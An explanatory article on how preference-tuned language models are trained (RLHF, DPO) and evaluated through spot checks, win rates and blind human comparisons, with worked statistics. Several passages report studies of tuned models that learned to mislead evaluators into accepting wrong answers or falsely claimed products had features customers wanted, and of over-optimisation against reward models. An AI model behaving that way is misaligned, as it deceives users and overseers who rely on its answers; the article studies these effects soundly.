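# Judging whether preference-tuned language models have improved: spot checks and systematic evaluation

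## How preference tuning works and what "better aligned" can mean

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which answer in each pair somebody preferred, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write answers of the preferred kind. The resulting model is called preference-tuned, whichever method the developer used. Developers often describe such a model as "better aligned with human feedback", sometimes based on a large test and sometimes only on a spot check, an informal reading of the model's answers to a few prompts. Whether the evidence supports this description depends on what the tuning does to the model and what the speaker means by the phrase.

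*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the usual order of the stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large amount of text. At this point it continues text and does not answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers to instructions. Preference tuning comes next, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Preference tuning matters most for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging or a reply is tactful. For these, the developer relies on someone's choice between responses.

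### Collecting a preference pair

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a customer asks how to review a product. The chosen answer politely directs the customer to the right page of their account, while the rejected one begins "Yo, just leave some quick stars or whatever".

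Real pairs are seldom so clear-cut, and collecting them takes care. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open set of about 40,000 comparisons built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The team took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Three to five people then compared the two answers on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". The scale had no midpoint, but annotators could declare both answers invalid. They also gave their reasons in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not consult a language model.

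The team then dropped any comparison if even one annotator had declared both answers invalid. From each remaining comparison, they kept the three ratings closest to one another, and discarded the comparison if those three were still more than two points apart. The rounded average of the three became the label. Agreement in the finished set is very high (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filtering. The figure measures agreement only on the comparisons that were kept, so it is a weaker guide to how much people agree when they first read two answers.

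Unfiltered choices are noisier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but the figures suggest a limit on how well any model can fit such labels. If people often choose differently the second time, a model that matches their first choices perfectly is partly fitting noise.

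The judge can be a model instead of a person. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined four open preference sets. Two of them, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, contain human choices, while GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o rated those in the Tülu 3 mixture. The demonstration in OpenAI's guide uses no judge. A model writes both answers, under instructions to be wildly enthusiastic in one and "terse, factual" in the other, and the enthusiastic one is designated the chosen answer in advance. When a model is said to match "human feedback", it is therefore worth checking who or what supplied the preferences.

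### The first route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

The older way of using the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first applied SFT, then asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They used those pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

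People supply choices, however, and a reward model has to supply scores. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The reward model gives an answer $y$ the score $r(x,y)$; $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for the scores of the two answers, and $e$ is the constant 2.718…. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

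The language model then practises against the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model as it stood before preference tuning. KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second: let the tuned model write answers, take the log of how much likelier each one is under the tuned model than under the reference model, and average. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

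The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the errors in it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported an early case of this problem, now known as over-optimisation, in which summaries improved at first and then got worse with further optimisation against the score. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a higher value keeps the model closer to where it started.

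### The second route: direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires a second network and a great deal of sampling during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which requires neither. DPO has since become a standard alternative for models whose weights anyone can download, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

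The derivation is short. Let $\rho(y)$ stand for how many times likelier an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is under a tuned model than under the reference model. For any reward $r$, the ideal solution to the penalised problem above has

$$\rho(y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model is the reference model with its probabilities multiplied up for high-scoring answers and down for low-scoring ones. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

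$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting it into the reward model's training objective gives the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

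$\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over $D$, the set of preference pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is $\rho(y)$ for the model in training, which is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to the answer divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to it. The term $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$ is the answer's implicit reward, a constant times the log of how much more likely the answer has become since tuning began. The loss falls when the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward have the most weight in each update.

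A small calculation shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose that tuning makes the chosen answer twice as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely, so that the odds between them shift by a factor of four. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 80%, and the loss drops from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift gives only 53% and a loss of 0.63. Reaching 80% would then take a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million. This is possible because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, so a shift of 7% per token over 200 tokens is enough, but a low $\beta$ still pushes the model much further from its starting point. OpenAI lets developers set $\beta$ between 0 and 2 and suggests starting at about 1, although its demonstration uses 0.1.

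The loss would be the same if the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the gap. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more likely to write the answers people chose, and it doesn't show what has happened to the many answers that appear in no pair.

### Win rate, and the three things it needs

To find out whether people like the tuned model's answers, one has to let it write some and compare them with something. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to a stated baseline's. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write it as an average:

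$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\; y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

The prompts come from a distribution $p$, the answers $y$ from the model under test and $y_0$ from the baseline model $\pi_0$, and $P$ is the probability that this particular judge prefers $y$ to $y_0$. They prove that any measure that respects both the preferences and how often each prompt and answer occurs must be a win rate of this kind, up to a rescaling of $P$. But a model's win rate also depends on the choice of prompt distribution, baseline model and judge.

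A model's win rate depends partly on the baseline it is compared with. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but the same model won 71% when Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples before GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions.

The choice of judge matters as much. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from an SFT model with summaries from a PPO-tuned one. Human judges preferred the SFT summary 43% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 27% of the time when asked simply which summary was better, and 32% when the question also mentioned conciseness. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that raw verdicts from a model judge can also rank models in a different order from human votes.

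As for the prompts, the DPO model in the same work by Rafailov and colleagues beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts about 61% of the time. On news articles it managed 36%. (The human summaries were different too, so some of the drop may come from a tougher baseline.)

The choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge, even when every model is compared against the same baseline. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* by testing 22 baselines on a benchmark of 750 prompts. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, made the worst baseline. It beat every rival on roughly 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not show which rival was better. A claim such as "our model has a 70% win rate" is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline.

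### Five claims in one phrase

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calls the evaluation of preference-tuned models "both under-specified and multi-dimensional". Much of the trouble is that "better aligned with human feedback" can stand for any of these claims:

1. The model fits its training pairs.
2. It fits new pairs from the same source.
3. People prefer its new answers to those of a stated baseline.
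4. That gain holds on other kinds of prompt and for other people.
5. The model meets written standards of honesty and safety.

None of these guarantees the next. A model can fit its training pairs by memorising them, so developers need held-out pairs that they don't use for training or for any decision during development. Fitting held-out pairs is stronger evidence, but it only shows that the model can rank existing answers, often ones it would rarely write itself. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the DPO loss can improve without an improvement in win rate. A good score on training or held-out pairs therefore doesn't show whether people prefer what the model now writes.

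Alignment also depends on whose preferences are used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had tuned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data only slightly less accurately than the choices of those in it (69.6% against 72.4%). These results are encouraging, but the outside labellers came from the same hiring firms.

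A much wider survey had less encouraging results. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that expressed different values, then gave the same prompts to 21 models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. When asked for four answers to a prompt, the models usually produced none that leaned towards traditional values or towards economic and physical security. If annotators never see the kind of answer they would prefer, they cannot record that preference, however many answers they label.

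Written standards are also a separate matter, because a standard can forbid what people enjoy reading. Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict when they told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A model might also satisfy a rule on honesty but lose comparisons because it is blunt.

Preference tuning can make people more likely to approve of a model's answers without making those answers much more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model trained on ordinary human preference data. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After tuning, they accepted the model's answers more often, by 9.4 percentage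 points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. They accepted 70% of the wrong answers, up from 47%. Someone who measured only approval would have reported progress, even though the model's errors had become harder to catch.

The three-minute limit surely helped the model, and Llama-2-7B is an old system. But later work on the somewhat newer Llama-3-8B found a cruder version of the same effect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned shopping assistants on how satisfied a customer was right after the conversation, with a language model playing the customer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then counted false statements. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it in 12% of cases before tuning and 68% after.

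The available kinds of evidence reach different claims, and no single one reaches all five:

| Kind of evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Spot checks | That a particular good or bad answer occurs; none of the five claims as a general statement |
| Loss and accuracy during training | Fit to the training pairs and, with held-out pairs, fit to new pairs from the same source |
| Blind comparisons by people | That people prefer the new answers, for the prompts, baseline and judges in the test |
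| Model judges | The same claim at one remove, as far as the judge agrees with people |
| Tests on new prompts and domains | That the gain holds on other kinds of prompt; whether it holds for other people takes other people as judges |
| Safety tests | That the model meets written standards, for the behaviours and situations in the test |
| Records from deployed systems | Whether the gain and the standards hold up among real users, once the model is already in their hands |

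## Trying the model on a handful of prompts

A spot check of a newly tuned model usually takes a few minutes. The developer types some prompts into a chat window, compares the answers with those from the model before tuning, and decides whether the new ones are better. The developer generally knows which model produced which answer and seldom decides beforehand what would count as an improvement.

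Some people spot-check more carefully. The online lesson *Shape model behavior* has the learner compare a model before SFT, after SFT and after DPO. The learner starts with some baseline prompts, then adds three that resemble the SFT data and three that don't. The learner uses a fresh chat for each version and keeps the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, the same so that a difference in settings isn't mistaken for an effect of the tuning.

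Journalists compare commercial models in much the same way. For Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 vs GPT-4*, a writer tried both models on seven tasks. One was to write the opening of a dystopian novel in which people pay for fresh air. The writer preferred GPT-5's answer, finding it "tighter, more original and emotionally sharper".

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about this habit. They recruited on social media and nearly all respondents were technical, so the results describe keen users rather than the public. Of the respondents, 82% had tested a model informally with their own prompts. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work (74%) and comparing the answers of different models (65%). About half improvised their prompts, and only 39% reran a prompt to see whether the answer was stable.

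The same team collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Reviewers differed in how hard or vague their tasks were, how much background they gave, and what they valued, such as clarity, tone or code they could paste straight into a project. The team picked the 40 for variety, so the collection shows what reviewers look at but not how common each concern is.

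### What a quick reading can catch

Spot checks cost almost nothing, and some faults are obvious from a single answer. If a model repeats one sentence until it runs out of space, or replies to an English question in Chinese, the developer can look for the bug before paying for a larger test. Detecting such faults takes no statistics, because one bad answer proves that the model can produce it.

A reader can also notice faults that nobody had thought to measure. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes one such fault in SmolLM3, a small open model released in 2025. After a first round of SFT, the benchmark scores looked fine, but when the team asked the model to play a character, such as a pirate, it ignored the request. They had put the request in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and a bug had removed the system message from every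 training example. Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores, so the scores would not have revealed it.

An earlier model from the same team had answered "How are you?" with equations because too much of its training data was about science. Hugging Face now advises developers to try every model by hand, even if its scores look good. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports this advice, since some testers had thought the model felt slightly off. Both faults in Hugging Face's models came from SFT data, but preference pairs go through similar processing, and a bug there would be just as easy to miss.

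Sometimes an impression leads to a measurement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to count those too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. When the habit got worse in GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced it to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Responses using that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained two thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

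The problem had not been found through a drop in test scores, so this case supports the use of informal impressions. But ten answers would probably not have been enough to find it, because one "little goblin" looks harmless. It took a great many people using the model, and then a count, to show a pattern.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) defend informal checks more generally. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and concluded that such checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems, not a failure of method. They mention a Google team that found ordinary rating scales inadequate for judging whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. They also cite a study of Microsoft teams that put 76.6% of their effort into manual testing.

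This argument supports doing spot checks more strongly than it supports relying on them alone. Van der Maden and colleagues themselves describe teams moving from informal checks to systematic ones. They also found that teams often collected evidence of failures but couldn't act on it because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the model or the document-retrieval software was at fault. Comparing a model before and after tuning makes the cause easier to identify, as long as the developer changes nothing else.

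### Whose prompts and whose standards

A spot check relies on one person's prompts and taste. To see how much this matters for coding problems, Itzhak and colleagues made up four users, from a beginner who wants everything explained to an advanced developer who wants concise code. They then had a model rewrite each problem as each user might have put it. One original problem asked for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, a statistics student asks for readable code, with a short explanation before each block and a recap at the end. For comparison, the team also made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

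Two models answered every version, and a panel of model judges compared the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges decided on qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with the user's work. These are the win rates of GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o on 100 problems:

| Imagined user | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalised prompts |
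|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

In the column for the original prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate goes from 9% to 88% even though only the judges' idea of the user changes. For the beginner, personalising the prompts reverses the result, while a neutral rewrite barely changes it. Both models solved roughly nine in ten of the original problems, so most of these verdicts were about style. The effect was not universal. When the team compared a larger and a smaller version of Qwen3, the larger one won 54% of the time for the beginner with all three kinds of prompt.

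No actual beginner took part. The judges were models, and one of them, GPT-5.1, was also a contestant. Favouritism doesn't explain the reversal, since the beginner's figures hardly changed when the team excluded judges that were also contestants (14% on the original prompts, 93% on the personalised ones). Real students might still choose differently. Six graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. On the personalised prompts, the check covered only eight comparisons, and agreement was too low to support a conclusion. The personalised prompts were also longer and asked for more, so it is hard to say which change mattered. The experiment is good evidence that two sensible testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of models, but it doesn't show how often real users would.

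Votes by real users show a milder version of the same pattern. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studied comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers. Meta's Llama-3-70B won 57% of the votes against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on writing prompts, but 44% on science and coding prompts. Answers with humour and an expressive tone tended to win on the writing prompts and lose on the technical ones. A developer who tried only stories and poems would have picked a different model from one who tried only code.

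VibeCheck is a system that quantifies such impressions. A language model reads small batches of answers from two models and proposes traits on which they differ, such as "formal or friendly". Two model judges then decide which answer in each pair has more of each trait. They judge every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops any trait on which the judges rarely agree or the two models hardly differ. Finally, a simple statistical model uses the remaining traits to predict which model wrote an answer and which answer the user preferred.

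On the Llama comparisons, the traits predicted which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and which answer people preferred 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The traits are therefore much better for telling two models apart than for predicting which one people prefer. A ready-made list of ten common traits predicted preferences about equally well.

The idea is still useful for someone doing a spot check, because it turns an impression like "It feels friendlier" into a claim that another person can test on new answers. But when Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to answers from people and from GPT-3.5, it found most of the differences that human readers had reported but missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts, which is a serious gap. It can also find different traits each time it runs.

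### What ten prompts can show

Suppose that a developer tries ten prompts and prefers the tuned model's answer on eight of them. Let's assume for now that the prompts are a fair sample and the reader is impartial. If the two models were equally good, each comparison would be like tossing a coin. There are 45 ways to get eight wins in ten, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get ten, so the chance of eight or more is

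$$\frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{56}{1024} \approx 0.055$$

The old model could have won by the same margin, so we double this probability to get the two-sided p-value, which is about 0.11. That is the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, which would take nine wins out of ten (a p-value of about 0.02) rather than eight.

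It is more informative to ask which true win rates are compatible with the result. A standard answer is the Wilson interval. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of wins, $n$ is the number of prompts and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the tuned model wins eight of ten comparisons, the 95% Wilson interval for its true win rate runs from 49% to 94%. It might win nearly every time, or it might be no better than the old model.

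The simpler formula taught in most introductory courses, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 55% to 105%. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end makes the win look more secure than it is. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the formula for large samples.) In their simulations, the formula's intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, even with 100 items. When a model passes every item, the interval has zero width, even if the test had only ten items. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, either of which takes a few lines of code.

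A test with ten prompts can easily miss a real improvement too. If people would prefer the tuned model on 70% of all prompts, which would be a large gain, it still has only a 15% chance of winning nine or more out of ten. This chance is the test's statistical power, and because it is so low with few prompts, serious measurements of win rate often use hundreds of comparisons.

Rare faults are harder still. If a fault appears on 5% of prompts, the chance that ten prompts all miss it is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. We can also turn the question round and ask how high the failure rate $p$ could be if $n$ answers are all clean. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

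$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With $n = 10$, the solution is $p = 0.26$, so ten clean answers are compatible with a model that fails about a quarter of the time.

There is a handy shortcut for larger samples. Taking logs of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ prompts without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three.

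| Prompts, all with clean answers | Highest failure rate still plausible | Rule of three | Chance of missing a fault on 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | practically zero |

A developer can also use the rule to estimate how many prompts to try. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on one prompt in twenty, they need about 60 prompts. For a fault that occurs on one prompt in a thousand, they need about 3,000, which is more than most people will read.

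### Errors that more prompts do not cure

The calculations above assumed a fair sample of prompts and an impartial reader, and spot checks usually have neither. If the procedure is biased, adding prompts makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias.

Developers tend to try prompts like the ones they tuned the model for. Someone who has spent a month collecting preference pairs about customer complaints will naturally type in a customer complaint. Someone who tried the summarising model of Rafailov and colleagues only on Reddit posts would have missed its much lower win rate on news articles. *Shape model behavior* suggests adding three prompts unlike the training data, which takes little effort. Three prompts are too few to measure how well the tuning transfers, but they might reveal a serious failure.

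In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 39% of people kept a small set of test prompts, and 18% had a single "golden prompt" for judging a model quickly. Reusing the same prompts makes it easier to compare models. But if a developer keeps adjusting the tuning until the model answers the golden prompt well, that prompt is no longer held-out data, even if it never appears in a preference pair. Test prompts do sometimes appear in preference pairs. Hugging Face recommends searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test prompts and removing the matches, which works for ten prompts as well as for a public benchmark.

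The exact wording of a prompt can matter too. In the comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, neutral rewrites moved the win rate by at most seven points, but that rate is an average over 100 problems, and many individual verdicts could change without moving it much. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the result by ten points. Chat software also adds formatting around each message, so the text the model receives may differ from what the developer typed. The models before and after SFT may then be answering different inputs.

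People also often read only one answer per prompt, which is a problem because models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a model makes a particular mistake one time in four, someone who reads a single answer has a 75% chance of missing it. For a competition mathematics test with only 30 problems, Hugging Face averaged the scores of 64 answers to each problem.

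However, five answers to each of ten prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 50 prompts, because a model that handles a question well once will probably handle it well again. Bowyer and colleagues found that the introductory formula also fails on small tests whose questions come in related groups, and that the usual correction for grouping doesn't fix the problem.

Selective reporting can make even a fair test misleading. Suppose that a developer tunes ten versions of a model, none of them any better than the original, and tries each on ten new prompts. The chance that at least one version wins eight or more is

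$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

If the developer then reports that version's score and leaves out the other nine, colleagues will see an apparent improvement that is pure luck. The same happens on a smaller scale when someone pastes the three best answers into a presentation. The remedy is to report every version and every answer, and to test the chosen version again on new prompts.

Finally, someone who has worked on a model for weeks, and who knows which answers it wrote, can easily mistake an ambiguous difference for an improvement. A simple precaution is to hide the models' names. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site where users vote between unlabelled answers and learn only at the end which model they favoured. The results users posted were split, although people who post their results may not be typical.

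Hiding the models' names only partly blinds the reader, because an answer's style can show which model wrote it. VibeCheck's 80% accuracy came from traits such as tone and formatting, and a developer who knows the purpose of the tuning may be just as accurate. In OpenAI's demonstration of DPO, every chosen answer was wildly enthusiastic, so anyone who had seen the preference pairs could immediately recognize the tuned model. It is safer to give the unlabelled answers to people who had no part in the tuning and don't know what it was meant to change.

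## Blind comparisons by people

In a blind comparison, people see two unlabelled answers to the same prompt and say which is better. This is the most direct way to find out whether people prefer a tuned model's answers to a stated baseline's. Unlike a spot check, it requires the developer to choose the prompts, the baseline, the question people are asked and the number of judgments before anyone sees a result.

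In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (September 2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues wanted a small Arabic and English model to follow a set of principles drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven scholars spent about a year collecting some 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. The team trained versions of the model with and without this material, and the three senior scholars compared the versions' answers blind.

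### Choosing the prompts and the baseline

The prompts should represent whatever the claim is about. For a claim about customers' questions, the best source is a random sample of real questions that arrived after the training data was complete. Sencar and colleagues had no such questions, so each senior scholar wrote 50 new prompts after data collection ended. The team found none of the 150 prompts word for word in the training data, but six closely rephrased a training prompt. The team calculated that those six could have raised a tuned model's win rate by at most two percentage points.

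A comparison measures only the effect of what differs between a model and its baseline. The team trained three models the same way except for the new data: a plain model with none of it, an "examples" model with the example answers, and a "pairs" model with both the example answers and the preference pairs. The pairs model beat the plain one in 45.8% of judgments and lost in 12.7%, but this doesn't show that the preference pairs helped, because the examples model did at least as well against the plain one (51.3% to 14.4%) without them.

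Only a direct contest between the pairs model and the examples model isolates the effect of the pairs, and there the result was 28.0% to 20.9%. To learn what preference tuning did, a developer should therefore use the model from just before that step as the baseline. (All three models here also went through DPO on a large existing set of pairs, so the contest measures the value of the extra pairs and not of DPO itself.)

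The results also depended on who wrote the prompts. The examples model won 80% of judgments against the plain model on one scholar's prompts and 33% on another's.

### Showing the answers and recording the verdict

Besides hiding the models' names, the developer should randomize which answer comes first, separately for each prompt. Otherwise, a rater who tends to pick the first answer will favour one model throughout. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which includes a human test of image generators, also shuffled the order of the items for each rater. That way, tiredness at the end of a session doesn't always affect the same items.

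The same test included catch trials, which are comparisons with a clear right answer that show whether a rater is paying attention. The team decided in advance to exclude anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right, and excluded one of its four raters as a result. Setting the cut-off in advance matters because someone who has seen the results can find a reason to exclude the raters who disagree.

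Raters also need to know what "better" means. Sencar and colleagues gave their raters a list of criteria in rough order of priority, with factual correctness first and overall usefulness last. An invented quotation or study would normally outweigh an answer's other merits. They also told raters to ignore formatting.

The judges could choose either answer, declare a tie between two good answers, or mark both as failures. The option to fail both is valuable because a forced choice between two bad answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two good ones. However, the win rate then depends on how ties and double failures are counted. In the comparison between the pairs model and the examples model, they made up 51.1% of judgments. The pairs model's win rate was therefore 28% of all judgments, 57% of the decisive ones, or 54% if each undecided judgment counts as half a win. Any of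 these is defensible, but a reader needs to know which one the developer chose. Publishing the counts for all four options is safest.

### Measuring agreement

When several people judge the same prompt, the developer can check how far they agree. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

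$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two raters agree on 75% of prompts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa in the study by Sencar and colleagues was only 0.14 overall, and 0.04 for the pairs model against the examples model, which is very low for three experts who shared a written standard. The overall results still count, because all three experts clearly preferred the examples model to the plain one even though they often disagreed about individual prompts. Low agreement is also natural when two models are about equally good. But when agreement is this low, one person's verdict on one prompt is weak evidence of which model is better.

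### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose that raters would prefer the tuned model's answer on a share $p$ of all prompts, and that the test collects one decisive judgment on each of $n$ independent prompts. If the models were equally good, the observed share of wins would vary around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares the tuned model better when its share of wins is more than 1.96 standard errors above 50%, so the bar is at

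$$0.5 + \frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt n} = 0.5 + \frac{0.98}{\sqrt n}$$

If the true win rate is $p$, the observed share varies around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 80% power, the share has to clear the bar 80% of the time, which happens when $p$ is 0.84 standard errors above the bar:

$$p - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.5 + \frac{0.98}{\sqrt n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

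For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |

About 50 prompts are enough to detect a true win rate of 70%, 200 to detect 60% and 780 to detect 55%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges in medicine, gives 114 for a win rate of 65% at 90% power, almost the same as the figure in the table.

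A simpler formula works for quick estimates. Since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is close to 0.5 unless one model is far better, $n$ is roughly $2/\delta^2$ for 80% power, where $\delta$ is the margin $p - 0.5$. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the matching rule for 90% power, $2.63/\delta^2$. Either way, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

Small margins are common. Lee found that 17.6% of Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had a margin of ten points or less. By the rule above, even a ten-point margin takes about 260 votes to detect reliably.

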